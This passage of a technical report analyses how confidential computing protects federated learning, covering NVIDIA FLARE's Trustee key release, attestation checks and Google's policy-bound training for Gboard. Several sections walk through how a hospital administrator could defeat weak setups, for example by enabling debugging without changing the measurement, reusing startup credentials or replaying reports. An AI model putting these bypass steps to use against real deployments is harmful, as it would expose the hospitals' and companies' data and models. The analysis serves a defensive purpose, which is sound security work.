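A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical result. Hospital A could then review the source, build the image itself and compare its measurement with the company's. *Dstack* (2025), which describes a system for running containers in TEEs, explains that this step is necessary because attestation identifies the running program but can't show that it came from the source code people reviewed.

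In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 applications of TEEs and could reproduce the measurements of only ten. For 88 applications, the source code or a reference value was missing. Another three were reproducible only after the developers supplied unpublished details, such as the folder they had built the program in. Two projects generated a new certificate during every build, so their measurements could never match. In interviews, 10 of 12 developers said they didn't prioritise reproducibility.

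Those ten successes include the three that needed help, so an outsider could reproduce seven from public instructions alone. Four of the ten were among the 15 projects that ran on AMD SEV-SNP. The build tool seemed to matter more than the chip. Among non-academic projects, Wilde and colleagues reproduced three of the seven that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto, which can fix the exact version of every component, but only three of the 57 with no stated build tool. These numbers are small, and teams that choose tools like Bazel may simply care more about reproducibility.

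One of the AMD successes was SecretVM, a confidential virtual machine from Secret Network. According to Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields*, SecretVM's measurement covers the root file system and the file that lists the application's containers, as well as the kernel and firmware. An outsider can therefore reproduce a measurement that covers the application on the same kind of chip that FLARE uses.

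FLARE's documented layout would make this less useful. Hospital A could rebuild the kernel and the initial RAM disk and get the right measurement, but it still wouldn't know which training script was on the encrypted disk. Someone with the disk key could change the script and keep the same start-up files without changing the measurement. It would be better to put the open training code on a readable disk under dm-verity and send the secret network separately, encrypted, after attestation.

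If a site also needs a writable disk, the builder doesn't have to know the disk's encryption key. At the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2026), Matias Vara Larsen of Red Hat proposed encrypting the root disk when the machine first starts, with a random key that the key broker stores. The machine would still have to check the original disk before encrypting it, or it would encrypt whatever the host had put there.

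Reproducible builds don't catch GradLock either if it is in a library that both the company and hospital A download. A tampered compiler that both use can also produce identical bad images.

#### Signed provenance

A build service can instead sign a statement of which source code and tools it used. This statement, called provenance, helps investigators trace a bad program, and the signature makes it hard to alter later. But the hospitals still have to trust the signer. Lebon (2026), in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, notes that a builder can publish a list of harmless components and still put malware in the image.

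Running the build inside a TEE reduces this dependence on the signer. In *Attestable builds* (2025), an open-source builder downloads the source code into a TEE and records the code's hash before running any build instructions. The chip then signs evidence that links the builder, the source code and the finished program. The prototype took 42 seconds longer to start, and builds took 14 percent longer. Nobody has to repeat the build, so the method also works for source code that is hard to build reproducibly.

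The hospitals then need to trust the builder program, but they can check it once and use it for many images. *Kettle* (2026) makes its builder's own image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm its measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies attested builds to source code that its owner keeps private. All of these designs require trust in the chip that runs the build. Their builders also compile any malicious code in the source, so someone still has to review the source.

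#### Splitting the work

The federation can also divide the build among organizations with different interests. The company could write the training code, hospital A could review it, and the company and hospital B could each build the image on their own machines. The person who registers reference values would accept a value only if both builders had obtained it. One dishonest employee or one compromised machine would then not be enough to get a tampered image accepted. Hospital C wouldn't have to build anything, but it would have to trust that the company and hospital B had not colluded.

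Checking the measurement by rebuilding the image works only if the build is reproducible, because otherwise two honest builders get different values. If the build isn't reproducible, staff from the company and a hospital can carry out a single build together on a freshly installed machine and record every input. Building together makes it harder to slip in a change during the build, but it can't reveal a change already in the base image or a library.

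### One changed line

Suppose one line of the approved training script writes the number of records in each batch to the application log. An administrator at hospital B who wants to steal the company's model changes that line to write the weights instead.

In a badly built image, the script is on a disk without encryption or dm-verity. The builder has turned on `kernel-hashes`, so the evidence looks thorough. The administrator shuts the machine down, opens the disk file with a standard tool, edits the line and restarts. The measurement stays the same because the firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk and command line haven't changed. The verifier approves the machine, the company sends its network, and the script writes the weights to a log that the administrator can read.

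Encrypting the disk with dm-crypt alone, as FLARE's partition table describes, stops this administrator if the disk tool rejects tampered headers, but not a builder who still has the disk key.

In a well-built image, dm-verity protects the disk, and its root hash is on the command line. The administrator can still edit the file, but the changed block no longer matches its hash, so the machine can't read it. Recalculating all the hashes produces a new root hash, which doesn't match the one on the command line. If the administrator changes the command line as well, the measurement changes, so the verifier rejects the machine and the company never sends its network.

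A dishonest builder at the company could try something similar by adding a line of code to the image that hides patient records in the update. The builder can calculate a valid reference value for the altered image, but hospital A has built its own image from the source code it reviewed and gets a different value, so it refuses to approve the company's image. If the line was already in the source code and the hospital's reviewers missed it, both images contain it, the values match and the training goes ahead.

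## Checking the evidence and releasing the keys

Hospital A's machine can't open its encrypted disk until a verifier has approved its evidence and a key broker has sent the key.

### The steps from nonce to training

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps for a company whose model answers queries on someone else's machine. A training site can follow nearly the same order:

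1. The company encrypts its files and gives the key broker the key, along with the rules for releasing it.
2. Hospital A's administrator starts the confidential virtual machine.
3. The verifier sends the machine a fresh nonce.
4. A program inside the machine collects signed evidence from the processor and, if there is one, the graphics processor (GPU). The evidence includes the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the evidence with the reference values and a policy.
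6. The key broker checks who is asking and what the verifier concluded.
7. The key broker sends the key over an encrypted channel.
8. The machine decrypts the files in protected memory and starts the training software.

At step 5 the verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state.

The channel in step 7 has to end inside the TEE. Otherwise hospital A's staff could let the genuine machine pass the check and collect the key on a different computer. To prevent this, the machine can create a key pair and put a hash of the public key into its hardware report. Staff who forward the messages then see only encrypted data. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* says that reports in Contrast, a confidential computing product, carry a digest of the nonce and of the machine's public key for encrypted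 connections.

### Trustee and the people who run it

FLARE uses Trustee, an open-source key broker and verifier from the Confidential Containers project. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* divides it into three services:

- The Key Broker Service receives all requests and hands out secrets.
- The Attestation Service checks the hardware evidence.
- The Reference Value Provider Service stores the reference values.

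The Attestation Service first checks that the evidence carries a valid signature from the chip maker's chain of keys. It then extracts facts such as the measurement and the firmware version, compares them with the reference values under an attestation policy, and writes the result into a token. The Key Broker Service applies a release policy to this token and to the name of the requested secret. FLARE's setup stores the secrets in HashiCorp Vault, a separate storage program, as NVIDIA's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes.

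Whoever runs Trustee can release any key. The operator has an administrator's key that can change both policies, so they can approve any measurement. They may also be able to read the secrets directly, because Trustee by default stores them as files on its own disk. Confidential Containers therefore recommends running Trustee in a trusted environment, such as a local server, a trusted third party's machine or another TEE. In *Chapter 1. Discover*, from the manual for its version of Trustee, Red Hat puts Trustee on a separate cluster from the machines it checks.

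In Confidential Containers, Trustee is meant to work on behalf of the virtual machine's owner. For the three hospitals, this suggests that the company should run Trustee, since a hospital that ran it could give itself the key to the company's files. But the hospitals also depend on the release policy to keep a tampered aggregator from starting. If the company ran Trustee alone, it could approve an aggregator that stores each hospital's updates. The hospitals could have a neutral organisation run Trustee, or run their own verifier and check the aggregator before they connect.

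FLARE's roles don't encourage this separation. The project administrator approves participants, starts the image build, deploys Trustee and is the only person who can download results. Having two organisations build the image separately achieves little if one person can change the release policy afterwards. NVIDIA also tells the administrator to get the policy key from the FLARE team. A federation should generate its own, which takes two commands.

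Kodem's *CVE-2025-61779* reports that Trustee versions before 0.15.0 didn't check whether someone sending a request to the attestation-policy endpoint had the right key, so outsiders could interfere with the policies too.

A key broker also has to be online whenever a site starts. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security firm CENSUS, compares a broker with a virtual security chip that locks the disk key to the machine's measured state. With the virtual chip, the machine can unlock its own disk without a network, but nobody can revoke the key from outside, so a company that may have to expel a hospital needs a broker. But revoking a key only blocks the next start, because a running machine already has the key in memory.

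### Reading FLARE's release policy

NVIDIA gives an example of a release policy for FLARE. With the long field name and the measurement shortened, it reads:

```
default allow = false
allow {
  input[...]["snp"]["measurement"] == "Cwa8qBJi...Z92k"
}
```

The first line refuses all requests by default. The rest allows requests from a machine whose AMD evidence contains one particular measurement. The measurement is written in base64, which is more compact than the hexadecimal that *sev-snp-measure* prints. In hexadecimal it would begin with 0b06bc, and if an administrator pasted in that version, the policy would refuse every machine.

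The rule doesn't test the chip's firmware version or whether debugging is on. NVIDIA relies on Trustee's default attestation policy for everything except the measurement. But according to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the attestation policy only produces a status, which can be "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" or "none". The release policy has to test that status, and FLARE's example doesn't.

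Hospital B's administrator could exploit this by editing the launch command. NVIDIA's example sets the launch policy to 0x30000, which leaves debugging off. Changing it to 0xB0000 turns debugging on without changing the measurement. Trustee would still release the key under the example rule, and the host could then read the model from memory.

| Release policy | Who can get the key |
|---|---|
| Allow all requests | Anyone who can reach the broker |
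| Trustee's default | Any genuine TEE, whatever software it runs |
| FLARE's example | A TEE with the approved measurement, even with debugging on |
| FLARE's example plus a test for "affirming" | A TEE with the approved measurement that also passes the attestation policy |

The first policy is meant for testing. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* includes it in a profile called Permissive and recommends the Restricted profile for real use. Trustee's default is easier to overlook. If the administrator forgets to load FLARE's policy, hospital B can get the key with any program that runs in a genuine TEE.

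Adding the test for "affirming" takes one line, but the attestation policy also has to suit the virtual machines. Confidential Containers wrote the default policy for machines started by a program called Kata, whereas FLARE starts its machines directly with QEMU, so the administrator may have to adapt the policy and supply more reference values. A good way to check the policy is to start a machine with debugging on and confirm that Trustee refuses it.

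The example also doesn't restrict which secret a machine can request. If the four machines each get a rule like this one, hospital A's machine could fetch the key to hospital B's disk. The approved software doesn't need that key, but an attacker who found a flaw in the software might request it. Trustee lets a rule specify the secret as well as the measurement, so each machine can be limited to its own key. The administrator has to replace the whole rule file to add a machine, so a mistake while adding hospital C could lock out hospital A or admit the wrong image.

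### Checking the graphics processor

InitApp doesn't use the GPU, so Trustee releases the disk key based only on the processor's evidence. FLARE's software checks the GPU later, and only if the site's settings require it.

The company therefore shouldn't put its network on the root disk. NVIDIA mentions a two-stage key release in its design but documents only one encrypted disk. A second key for the network, released after the GPU passes its check, would keep the network encrypted until then.

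An older edition of NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, a guide to FLARE's checks, lists 28 conditions for the GPU check, including a matching nonce, the expected driver and firmware versions, and matching measurements. The GPU evidence must also be linked to the processor's evidence. Otherwise hospital B could present good evidence from a GPU in another machine while training on a GPU whose data it can read.

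Trustee makes this link by collecting the GPU's evidence first and putting a hash of that evidence into the processor's report. The host can't swap the GPU's evidence in transit without invalidating the processor's report. According to Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), Intel's verifier can also evaluate all the components together, including the processor and GPU, and issue a single token.

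CENSUS tried Intel's method on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It didn't work there because of compatibility problems, so the team linked the checks by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce. The server inside the virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate.
2. The server returns the certificate with the processor's evidence, which includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
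3. The client checks the processor's signature, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
5. The server requests evidence from the GPU and passes on the resulting token, which the client validates with NVIDIA's online service.
6. The client uploads its program and data over the same connection.

The certificate shows that both attestation reports came from the same server. The client still has to trust that server to check the right GPU, particularly because the server chooses the nonce for that check. The processor's measurement therefore has to cover the server program.

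CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not its driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU, so the processor's side has to protect the driver, for example with dm-verity.

Support for joint checks is still immature. Red Hat's 2026 manual calls GPU attestation a technology preview and advises against using it in production. Red Hat's version of Trustee forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's online service, so the company that makes the GPU also checks its evidence.

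### How FLARE admits participants

After unlocking its disk, a site still has to join the federation. The current edition of NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes a mutual check. The site sends the aggregator a token, which on AMD machines is the hardware report in text form. The aggregator verifies it and replies with its own token, which the site verifies before taking part.

The checks continue during training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.confidential_computing.cc_manager* (2023) sets the default interval between checks to 600 seconds, although NVIDIA's deployment example uses 120. Each machine requests new tokens from all the others and gives each one 10 seconds to respond. The aggregator schedules the first job only after one round of these checks. FLARE also rejects any job that contains its own code.

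If a site finds an invalid token, it shuts itself down. If the aggregator finds one, it stops all running jobs and orders every site to shut down. This protects the model, but it also lets one hospital halt everyone's training, by accident or on purpose. A network fault that delays an answer past 10 seconds has the same effect.

#### Sites that FLARE doesn't check

FLARE checks only the sites on a list of confidential machines, and any other site passes automatically. If the administrator forgets to list hospital C, that hospital can join with an ordinary computer and receive the company's network in readable form. The list is empty by default, and while it is empty, FLARE accepts everyone's tokens without verifying them. The sites also rely on the aggregator to tell them which other machines to check. The company should compare the list with the full set of participants before the first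 job.

A missing GPU token can also go unnoticed. When a machine fails to produce one, FLARE's code can log the error and send the processor's token alone. The receiving machine verifies the tokens it gets but doesn't check that a GPU token is among them. When both tokens arrive, it verifies them separately, without linking them as Trustee can.

#### What the AMD check leaves out

NVIDIA's guide describes participants checking one another's hardware, software and configuration. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.confidential_computing.snp_authorizer* (2024) does less on AMD machines. It verifies the chip's signature with the tool AWS recommends for this, and confirms that it hasn't seen the report's nonce before. It doesn't compare the measurement with a reference value or check whether debugging is on.

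Hospital B could therefore get around Trustee. FLARE's startup kit, which contains the credentials for connecting to the aggregator, is on an unencrypted disk. The hospital's administrator could copy the kit to another confidential virtual machine running software that saves the model. This machine has its own disk, so it doesn't need a key from Trustee, and its AMD chip produces a genuine report. The published check wouldn't stop it from joining.

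The sender also chooses the nonce, so an attacker could collect reports in advance and use each one later, or pass on reports from another machine. FLARE stores 1,000 nonces by default. With four machines, each check adds four nonces, so if FLARE discards the oldest first, it would drop a nonce after about 250 checks, or nearly 42 hours at the default interval. It would then accept the same report again.

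FLARE lets developers replace this component. The company should use a version that sends its own nonce and compares each report with the four reference values and the agreed launch policy. The company could also have Trustee release each site's FLARE credentials, so that only a machine that has passed the first check can connect.

### What repeated checks can catch

In AMD's design, the launch measurement is final before the machine's software runs, so a report from the tenth hour of training contains the same measurement as one from the first minute. If an attacker uses a flaw in the training software to change its code in memory, all later checks still pass.

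Intel TDX also has four registers to which software can add measurements after startup. These can record a new program as it loads, but they rely on the running software to measure it. An attacker who already controls that software can load a program without recording it.

Repeated checks are more useful against a change of machine. If someone restarts hospital B with a different image, its next report contains a different measurement, and a verifier that compares measurements can catch the change. Even FLARE's current AMD check should catch a replacement machine that has no valid reports from a genuine chip.

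NVIDIA also says that repeated checks catch expired tokens. The code stores an expiry time for each token but never uses it. It requests a new token for every check, and an AMD report has no expiry date of its own.

### Two hospitals pass and one fails

Suppose hospitals A and C start the approved image, but hospital B's administrator has altered the initial RAM disk so that InitApp prints the disk key to the boot log, which the hospital can read. The aggregator is already running, and Trustee has a rule for each machine's approved measurement.

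| Step | Hospitals A and C | Hospital B | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee sends a nonce | The machine puts it in its report | The same | Nothing unusual |
| The machine sends its report | Valid signature, approved measurement | Valid signature, different measurement | Each boot log contains the machine's measurement |
| The machine requests its disk key | Trustee sends the key | Trustee refuses | Hospital B receives "Access denied by policy" |
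| The site registers with the aggregator | Both sides verify each other's tokens | It never gets this far | The aggregator records "Validated CC info" for A and C |
| The machines check one another | A, C and the aggregator pass | It isn't included | "Cross-site validation passed" |

Hospital B's evidence is genuine, so it fails only when Trustee applies the release policy. InitApp never receives the key, so the altered program has nothing to print. The refusal message comes from NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to testing Trustee.

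The aggregator's log has no record of the failure at hospital B, because the site never contacted the aggregator. Staff can find the cause by comparing the measurement in B's boot log with the reference value. But B's administrator controls that log and could edit it, so the company should also keep Trustee's records. The federation should require all three hospitals to join before a job starts, because if only A and C took part, they could work out each other's updates.

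Suppose hospital B starts the approved image and joins normally. Just after a check, its administrator replaces the machine with an ordinary computer that sends forged reports. This is the worst case, but it would be difficult to carry out, because FLARE checks tokens at every registration and the new machine would have to take over the existing connection without registering again.

At the default interval, the next check starts 600 seconds later. If each training round takes 90 seconds, the replacement can complete six rounds and receive the model for a seventh:

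$$600 \div 90 \approx 6.7$$

It may stay a little longer, because FLARE tries a failed signature check five times before rejecting a forged report, pausing for 10, 20, 40 and 60 seconds between tries. These pauses bring the total to at least 730 seconds, enough for eight complete rounds. With NVIDIA's example interval of 120 seconds, the total would be about 250 seconds, or two complete rounds.

The other machines run their own checks, but this may not help much. Each waits a random time, up to a fifth of the interval, before its first check. If they all start together, their checks fall within 120 seconds of one another, leaving at least 480 seconds with no checks.

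A shorter interval gives hospital B less time to send false updates. It does little to prevent theft, because the administrator has the company's network as soon as the replacement first receives it.

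## Publishing the permitted programs before data is uploaded

The three hospitals can meet, review the training code and agree on four reference values, but Google can't do that with the owners of millions of Android phones. A phone may also be offline when training starts, and so unable to check the training machines' evidence. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fixes which programs may process the data at the time of upload. Google publishes a list of these programs, and each phone encrypts its data so that only they can get the key.

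Google Research announced the system on 2 October 2026, in a post with the same title. Google has used it to train language models for Gboard. In Google's earlier system, each phone trained on its own data and sent an update every time it took part. Now each phone uploads its encrypted training data once, and servers do all the training.

### From the phone to the worker servers

The list of permitted programs is called an access policy. A key management service, which runs in TEEs, holds the decryption keys and enforces the policy. The chain of checks runs as follows:

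1. The phone downloads the key service's public key, its attestation evidence and the access policy.
2. The phone checks that the evidence comes from a genuine TEE, and that a public transparency log contains both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties the policy to it and uploads both to ordinary storage.
4. Later, the operator starts a root server in a TEE. The key service compares the root server's evidence with the policy and gives it the keys if they match.
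5. The root server checks the evidence of each worker server, opens an encrypted channel to it and hands it a share of the work.
6. The root server releases results with privacy noise added.

The phone checks only the key service, so it doesn't have to wait for the other servers, which may not exist yet. The operator also can't substitute a looser policy afterwards. In the original design, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), the phone encrypts its data with a fresh key and then encrypts that key with the policy attached, so decryption fails if anyone alters the policy.

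This arrangement also removes a weakness of FLARE's setup, in which whoever runs Trustee can rewrite the release rules. Google runs the key service, but the phones check its code, and the policy for an upload is fixed once the phone sends the data. Users still have to trust the chip maker and believe it isn't working with Google.

#### The transparency log

A transparency log is a public record that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Google signs the hash of each policy and each version of the key service, and publishes the signatures in Rekor. The log's operator then returns an inclusion proof, a signature confirming the entry. Google's servers pass this proof to the phones, so the phones don't have to contact Rekor.

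Without a log, Google could show a harmless policy to a researcher's phone and a different one to everyone else's. Eichner and colleagues first had phones compare hashes with an approved list and record what they had accepted, but an outsider would have to examine every phone to be sure of finding every policy. With the log, the outsider only has to watch for new entries signed with Google's key.

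### What an access policy contains

Daly and colleagues print an example policy for a training program. It has five main parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name of the program | A label under which the key service tracks the program's progress |
| Inputs and outputs | Uploads and saved progress may go in; encrypted progress and anonymised results may come out |
| Reference values for the root server | Expected values for its firmware, kernel, operating system and container |
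| Program | The full text of the Python program |
| Reference values for the workers | The same four layers for the worker servers |

Because the policy contains the whole program, publishing the policy also publishes the program. The example program stops with an error if it calculates a privacy loss above 0.58, on a scale explained below. The root server won't run any other program, so Google can't delete that check without writing a new policy, and the new policy wouldn't apply to data that phones have already uploaded.

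A policy can permit several programs and several versions of each. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that this lets engineers release new software without changing the policy at the same time. Usually only one version processes a given upload, but a reviewer has to read every version the policy permits, because the data are only as safe as the weakest version.

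Settings, starting weights and even the function that prepares each user's data can stay secret, because the operator can load them while the program runs. This doesn't break differential privacy as long as the function processes one person's data at a time, because the guarantee limits each person's influence whatever their data contain. If the function could process 100 people's data together, it could discard 99 records and return 100 copies of Alice's. The program would then add only enough noise to hide one contribution, although all 100 came from Alice's data. The published code therefore has to pass in one person's data at a time and clear the memory in between.

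### How Google arrived at training

In the 2024 design, a single service, the ledger, held the keys and recorded every use of every upload. Google first used the design in production to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the design found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days, whereas the previous method took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users.

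The privacy limit, epsilon, was ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week. Against a server that looked at individual uploads, the old method guaranteed only an epsilon of 10 per device per day. However, the old method added its noise on the phone, so its weaker guarantee didn't depend on a chip.

The ledger's records grew with the number of uploads, which Google Parfait's code repository, *Confidential Federated Compute*, calls a bottleneck. The newer key service keeps only a short record for each program, which might show that all data from before a certain date have used up their privacy budget.

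*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google used the key service in 2025 to study recordings made with its Recorder app. Phones whose owners had agreed to help improve the app uploaded encrypted transcripts. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorted the transcripts by topic inside a TEE, and Google received only noisy totals, with an epsilon of 1. Analysts could change the question they asked the model without a new policy, because the program adds noise to the totals regardless of the question.

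The choice of settings can also leak data in such a system. Cheu and colleagues' software limits how many groups each person may contribute to, and sets the limit at roughly the 83rd percentile of the number of groups people are in. Suppose Alice is either in the group "normal" or in both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes her encrypted upload with uploads from 82 fake people who are in one group and 17 who are in two. Alice then ranks 83rd of 100, so the limit is 1 if she is only in "normal" and 2 if she is also in "embarrassing". To prevent this leak, the policy permits only a differentially private version of the calculation.

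The 2026 system keeps the key service but replaces the fixed analytics software with whatever Python program the policy contains, including one that trains a model.

### Stopping the same round from coming out twice

Differential privacy assumes that the operator sees each noisy result once. Suppose the noise added to a total has a standard deviation of 20. If the operator runs the same calculation 100 times with fresh noise and averages the results, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 2. Reusing the same noise doesn't help, because the operator could run the calculation with and without one person and subtract the results to find that person's contribution.

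Training programs save their progress in encrypted form, because a program that could run only once would lose weeks of work whenever a server crashed. The key service records which saved state goes with the latest published result. The root server can release a result only if the key service updates that record in the same step.

Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten. If the root server fails in the middle of round 206, a replacement may continue from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, because no results from the rounds it would repeat have been released. It may not start from the progress saved after round 199, because it would then run round 200 again and release a second model with different noise.

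The operator could also try starting two replacements from round 205. Both could train as far as round 210, but once the first released its model, the record would change and the key service would refuse the second.

Someone could still try to cheat by erasing the record itself. To prevent this, the key service keeps its records and decryption keys together in the memory of several TEEs, which use a protocol called Raft to agree on every change. A majority has to agree, so a group of five would survive two crashes. Anyone who restarts the whole group to wipe the history also destroys the keys. An accident that stops most of the group would also destroy them, and Google would have to collect the data again.

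### Keys that expire after 30 days

The decryption keys have an expiry date, after which the key service erases them and nobody can read the uploads. If phones upload from day $x$ to day $y$ and the keys last 30 days, a program that starts on day $y$ can produce results for

$$30 - (y - x) \text{ days}$$

because the oldest uploads expire first. Six days of collecting leave 24 days for training, which is enough for a three-week run. Twelve days of collecting would bring in more phones but leave only 18 days, so the same run wouldn't finish.

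Users can't verify that the keys expire on time. A TEE has no trustworthy clock, so the key service takes the time from its host and checks only that it never goes backwards. If the host's clock is far off, new keys look expired or not yet valid, and phones refuse to upload. But the operator could stop the clock after the uploads are in. The data would then stay readable for longer than Google promised, though still only by the programs in the policy. Eichner and colleagues suggest using Roughtime, a protocol in which outside servers sign the time together with a fresh nonce.

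### What changed for Gboard

Daly and colleagues measure privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. A program $M$ satisfies it with budget $\rho$ if

$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 1$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are datasets that differ in one contributor's data, and $D_\alpha$, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of possible results are. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy. For a single total with bell-shaped noise, $\rho$ is the square of the most one person can change the total, divided by twice the variance of the noise. If a person can change the total by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the budget is 1/8, or 0.125. Budgets add up, so releasing the total again with fresh noise would bring it to 0.25.

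The team compared the two systems in three ways:

| Comparison | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese model:** data used in 3,000 rounds | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices | 17.8 million uploads |
| Time to reach them | 38 days, including training | About 6 days, before training |
| **English model, 5,000 rounds:** most times one device took part | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two turns | 561 | 1,822 |
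| Relative noise needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| **Live test of English models:** zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the earlier system, a phone had to be charging, on Wi-Fi and free when a round needed it. Of the 35.5 million Japanese phones, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Uploading takes much less effort than training, so few phones failed to complete an upload. Both systems used 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million over the whole run. On average, each phone that finished any work in the earlier system contributed about 2.3 times, while each upload in the new system was used about 1.1 times.

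Spreading the work evenly also saves privacy budget. Because all the uploads are already on the server, the program can go through the whole collection before using anyone's data again. The English model had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds of 6,500 each. The earlier system had to use whichever phones were available, and some were used again much sooner. The TEE reduces the noise only indirectly, by letting the server hold everyone's data and choose a better schedule without letting Google read the data.

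In the live test, Google gave different English models to groups of 3.5 million devices each. The new system's best model did about as well as the production model on typing speed and on how often people corrected Gboard's suggestions. It used a third of the production model's privacy budget, after adjusting for their different noise methods.

The gain looks smaller in epsilon. With the usual conversion and a failure probability of one in ten billion, budgets of 0.641 and 0.215 correspond to epsilons of at most about 8.3 and 4.7. Google had already trained Gboard models with lower budgets. Daly and colleagues reported a range from 0.0144 to 1.86 in their 2024 paper, but those guarantees depended on an honest server. Outsiders can now check the code that adds the noise.

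Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, which is far smaller than a modern chatbot, and larger models may need GPUs inside the TEEs. The team tried only one configuration per model, so the size of the gain and the best settings are uncertain. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses. If the system hid this, the same noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee. Side channels remain a weakness, which *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) addresses.

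### Raw data now leaves the phone

Many people would say this is no longer federated learning. A widely used definition from 2019 requires that each participant's raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Under the new system, phones send this raw data to Google's servers, where it may stay for weeks.

The 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that no longer depends on where the data are stored. Instead, participants must keep control of their data, of which programs can use them and of how well those programs anonymise the results. Google wrote this definition before announcing a system that needed it, so critics may reasonably suspect that it was written to suit the system. But the paper also says that calling a system federated learning has never been enough to describe its privacy, so the label alone shouldn't reassure anyone under the new definition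 either.

The practical case for the change is fairly strong. In the old system, users couldn't check the server, and models had to be small enough to train on a phone. Now anyone can read the permitted programs, and a phone won't upload data under a policy that isn't in the log.

The drawback of uploading raw data is that someone who broke the TEEs could get what millions of people typed. The hospitals would face the same risk if they sent encrypted records to attested servers. Google could have published its programs without taking this risk. Eichner and colleagues also describe a version in which phones still compute the updates and upload those encrypted. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines TEEs with cryptographic secure aggregation, so the chip isn't the only protection. Uploading raw data makes sense mainly where the better schedule or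 a larger model is worth the extra exposure, or where it saves a lot of work. Eichner and colleagues think central training in TEEs could greatly simplify federated learning between organisations.

### Who reads the log?

A log entry protects users only if somebody examines it. That person has to notice the new policy, understand the Python program, rebuild the software for the key service, the root server and the workers, and compare the hashes. Most phone owners will never do this, but Google has published instructions and invited outside researchers to try.

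There is little sign of a large audience. One snapshot of Google Parfait's repository shows 15 stars and six watchers, though this is weak evidence because a serious auditor can inspect the repository without starring or watching it. The same page describes a verifiable link between every program and its source code as an eventual goal, although Cheu and colleagues say that outsiders can already reproduce the key service and the processing software.

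Publishing the permitted programs may make users feel safer even if nobody checks the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a study in which more transparency made people more comfortable sharing data, though many misunderstood what the transparency meant.

A careful reader of a published program could catch real mistakes. For example, Daly and colleagues demonstrate the software with a short program that hides a running total by adding a random whole number from −10 to 10. If Alice raises the total by 1, then one time in 21 the result is a number that would have been impossible without her, and anyone who knew the other contributions would learn that she took part. The program wasn't meant as a privacy method, but a phone that checks only for a signature and a log entry would accept it if it were signed and logged.

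Publishing a policy also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it in time. Phones can accept the policy as soon as it is in the log, so a bad program could finish before a researcher opens the file. The log would still contain proof that the program was permitted, which should deter a company with a reputation to lose.

A stronger option is to require a second signature from an independent auditor before phones accept a policy. Eichner and colleagues' design allows this, but Google's production system didn't use it as of the paper's March 2025 revision. Phones could also refuse any policy less than a week old. A 2025 Transparency.dev talk proposes that signed statements about software should expire and make claims that others can disprove, which would give auditors specific claims to test.

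### Letting phones audit the server

Phones can do part of the checking. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes that a few randomly chosen phones check the server in every round. In this system, training stays on the phones, and one server with an Intel SGX enclave adds up the updates and the noise.

The system needs to stop the server operator from running two copies of the same round. The training method adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so the enclave has to keep state from earlier rounds. If it saves that state to disk, the operator can copy the file and start two enclaves from it. The operator could then run one enclave with one real phone and many fake phones that send zeros, and the other with only the fake phones. Both enclaves add the same noise, so subtracting one result from the other leaves the real phone's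 update. If the enclave saves nothing, a crash ends the training, and the operator can pretend that a crash happened while continuing to run the enclave with fake phones.

Each round therefore begins with an audit:

1. The enclave loads a chain of signed records from earlier rounds. The latest record names the phones that will audit this round.
2. Each auditor receives about 5 kilobytes of evidence. It checks the hardware's signature and the code, and makes sure that it hasn't already approved another enclave at this point in the chain.
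3. If everything is in order, the phone sends back a 64-byte signature.
4. Once enough auditors have signed, always more than half, the enclave picks the next auditors at random and adds a new record. Then it collects the updates.

A second copy of the round would need signatures from the same auditors, and the honest ones refuse to sign twice. The operator can't choose friendly auditors either, because the enclave picks them from a large pool.

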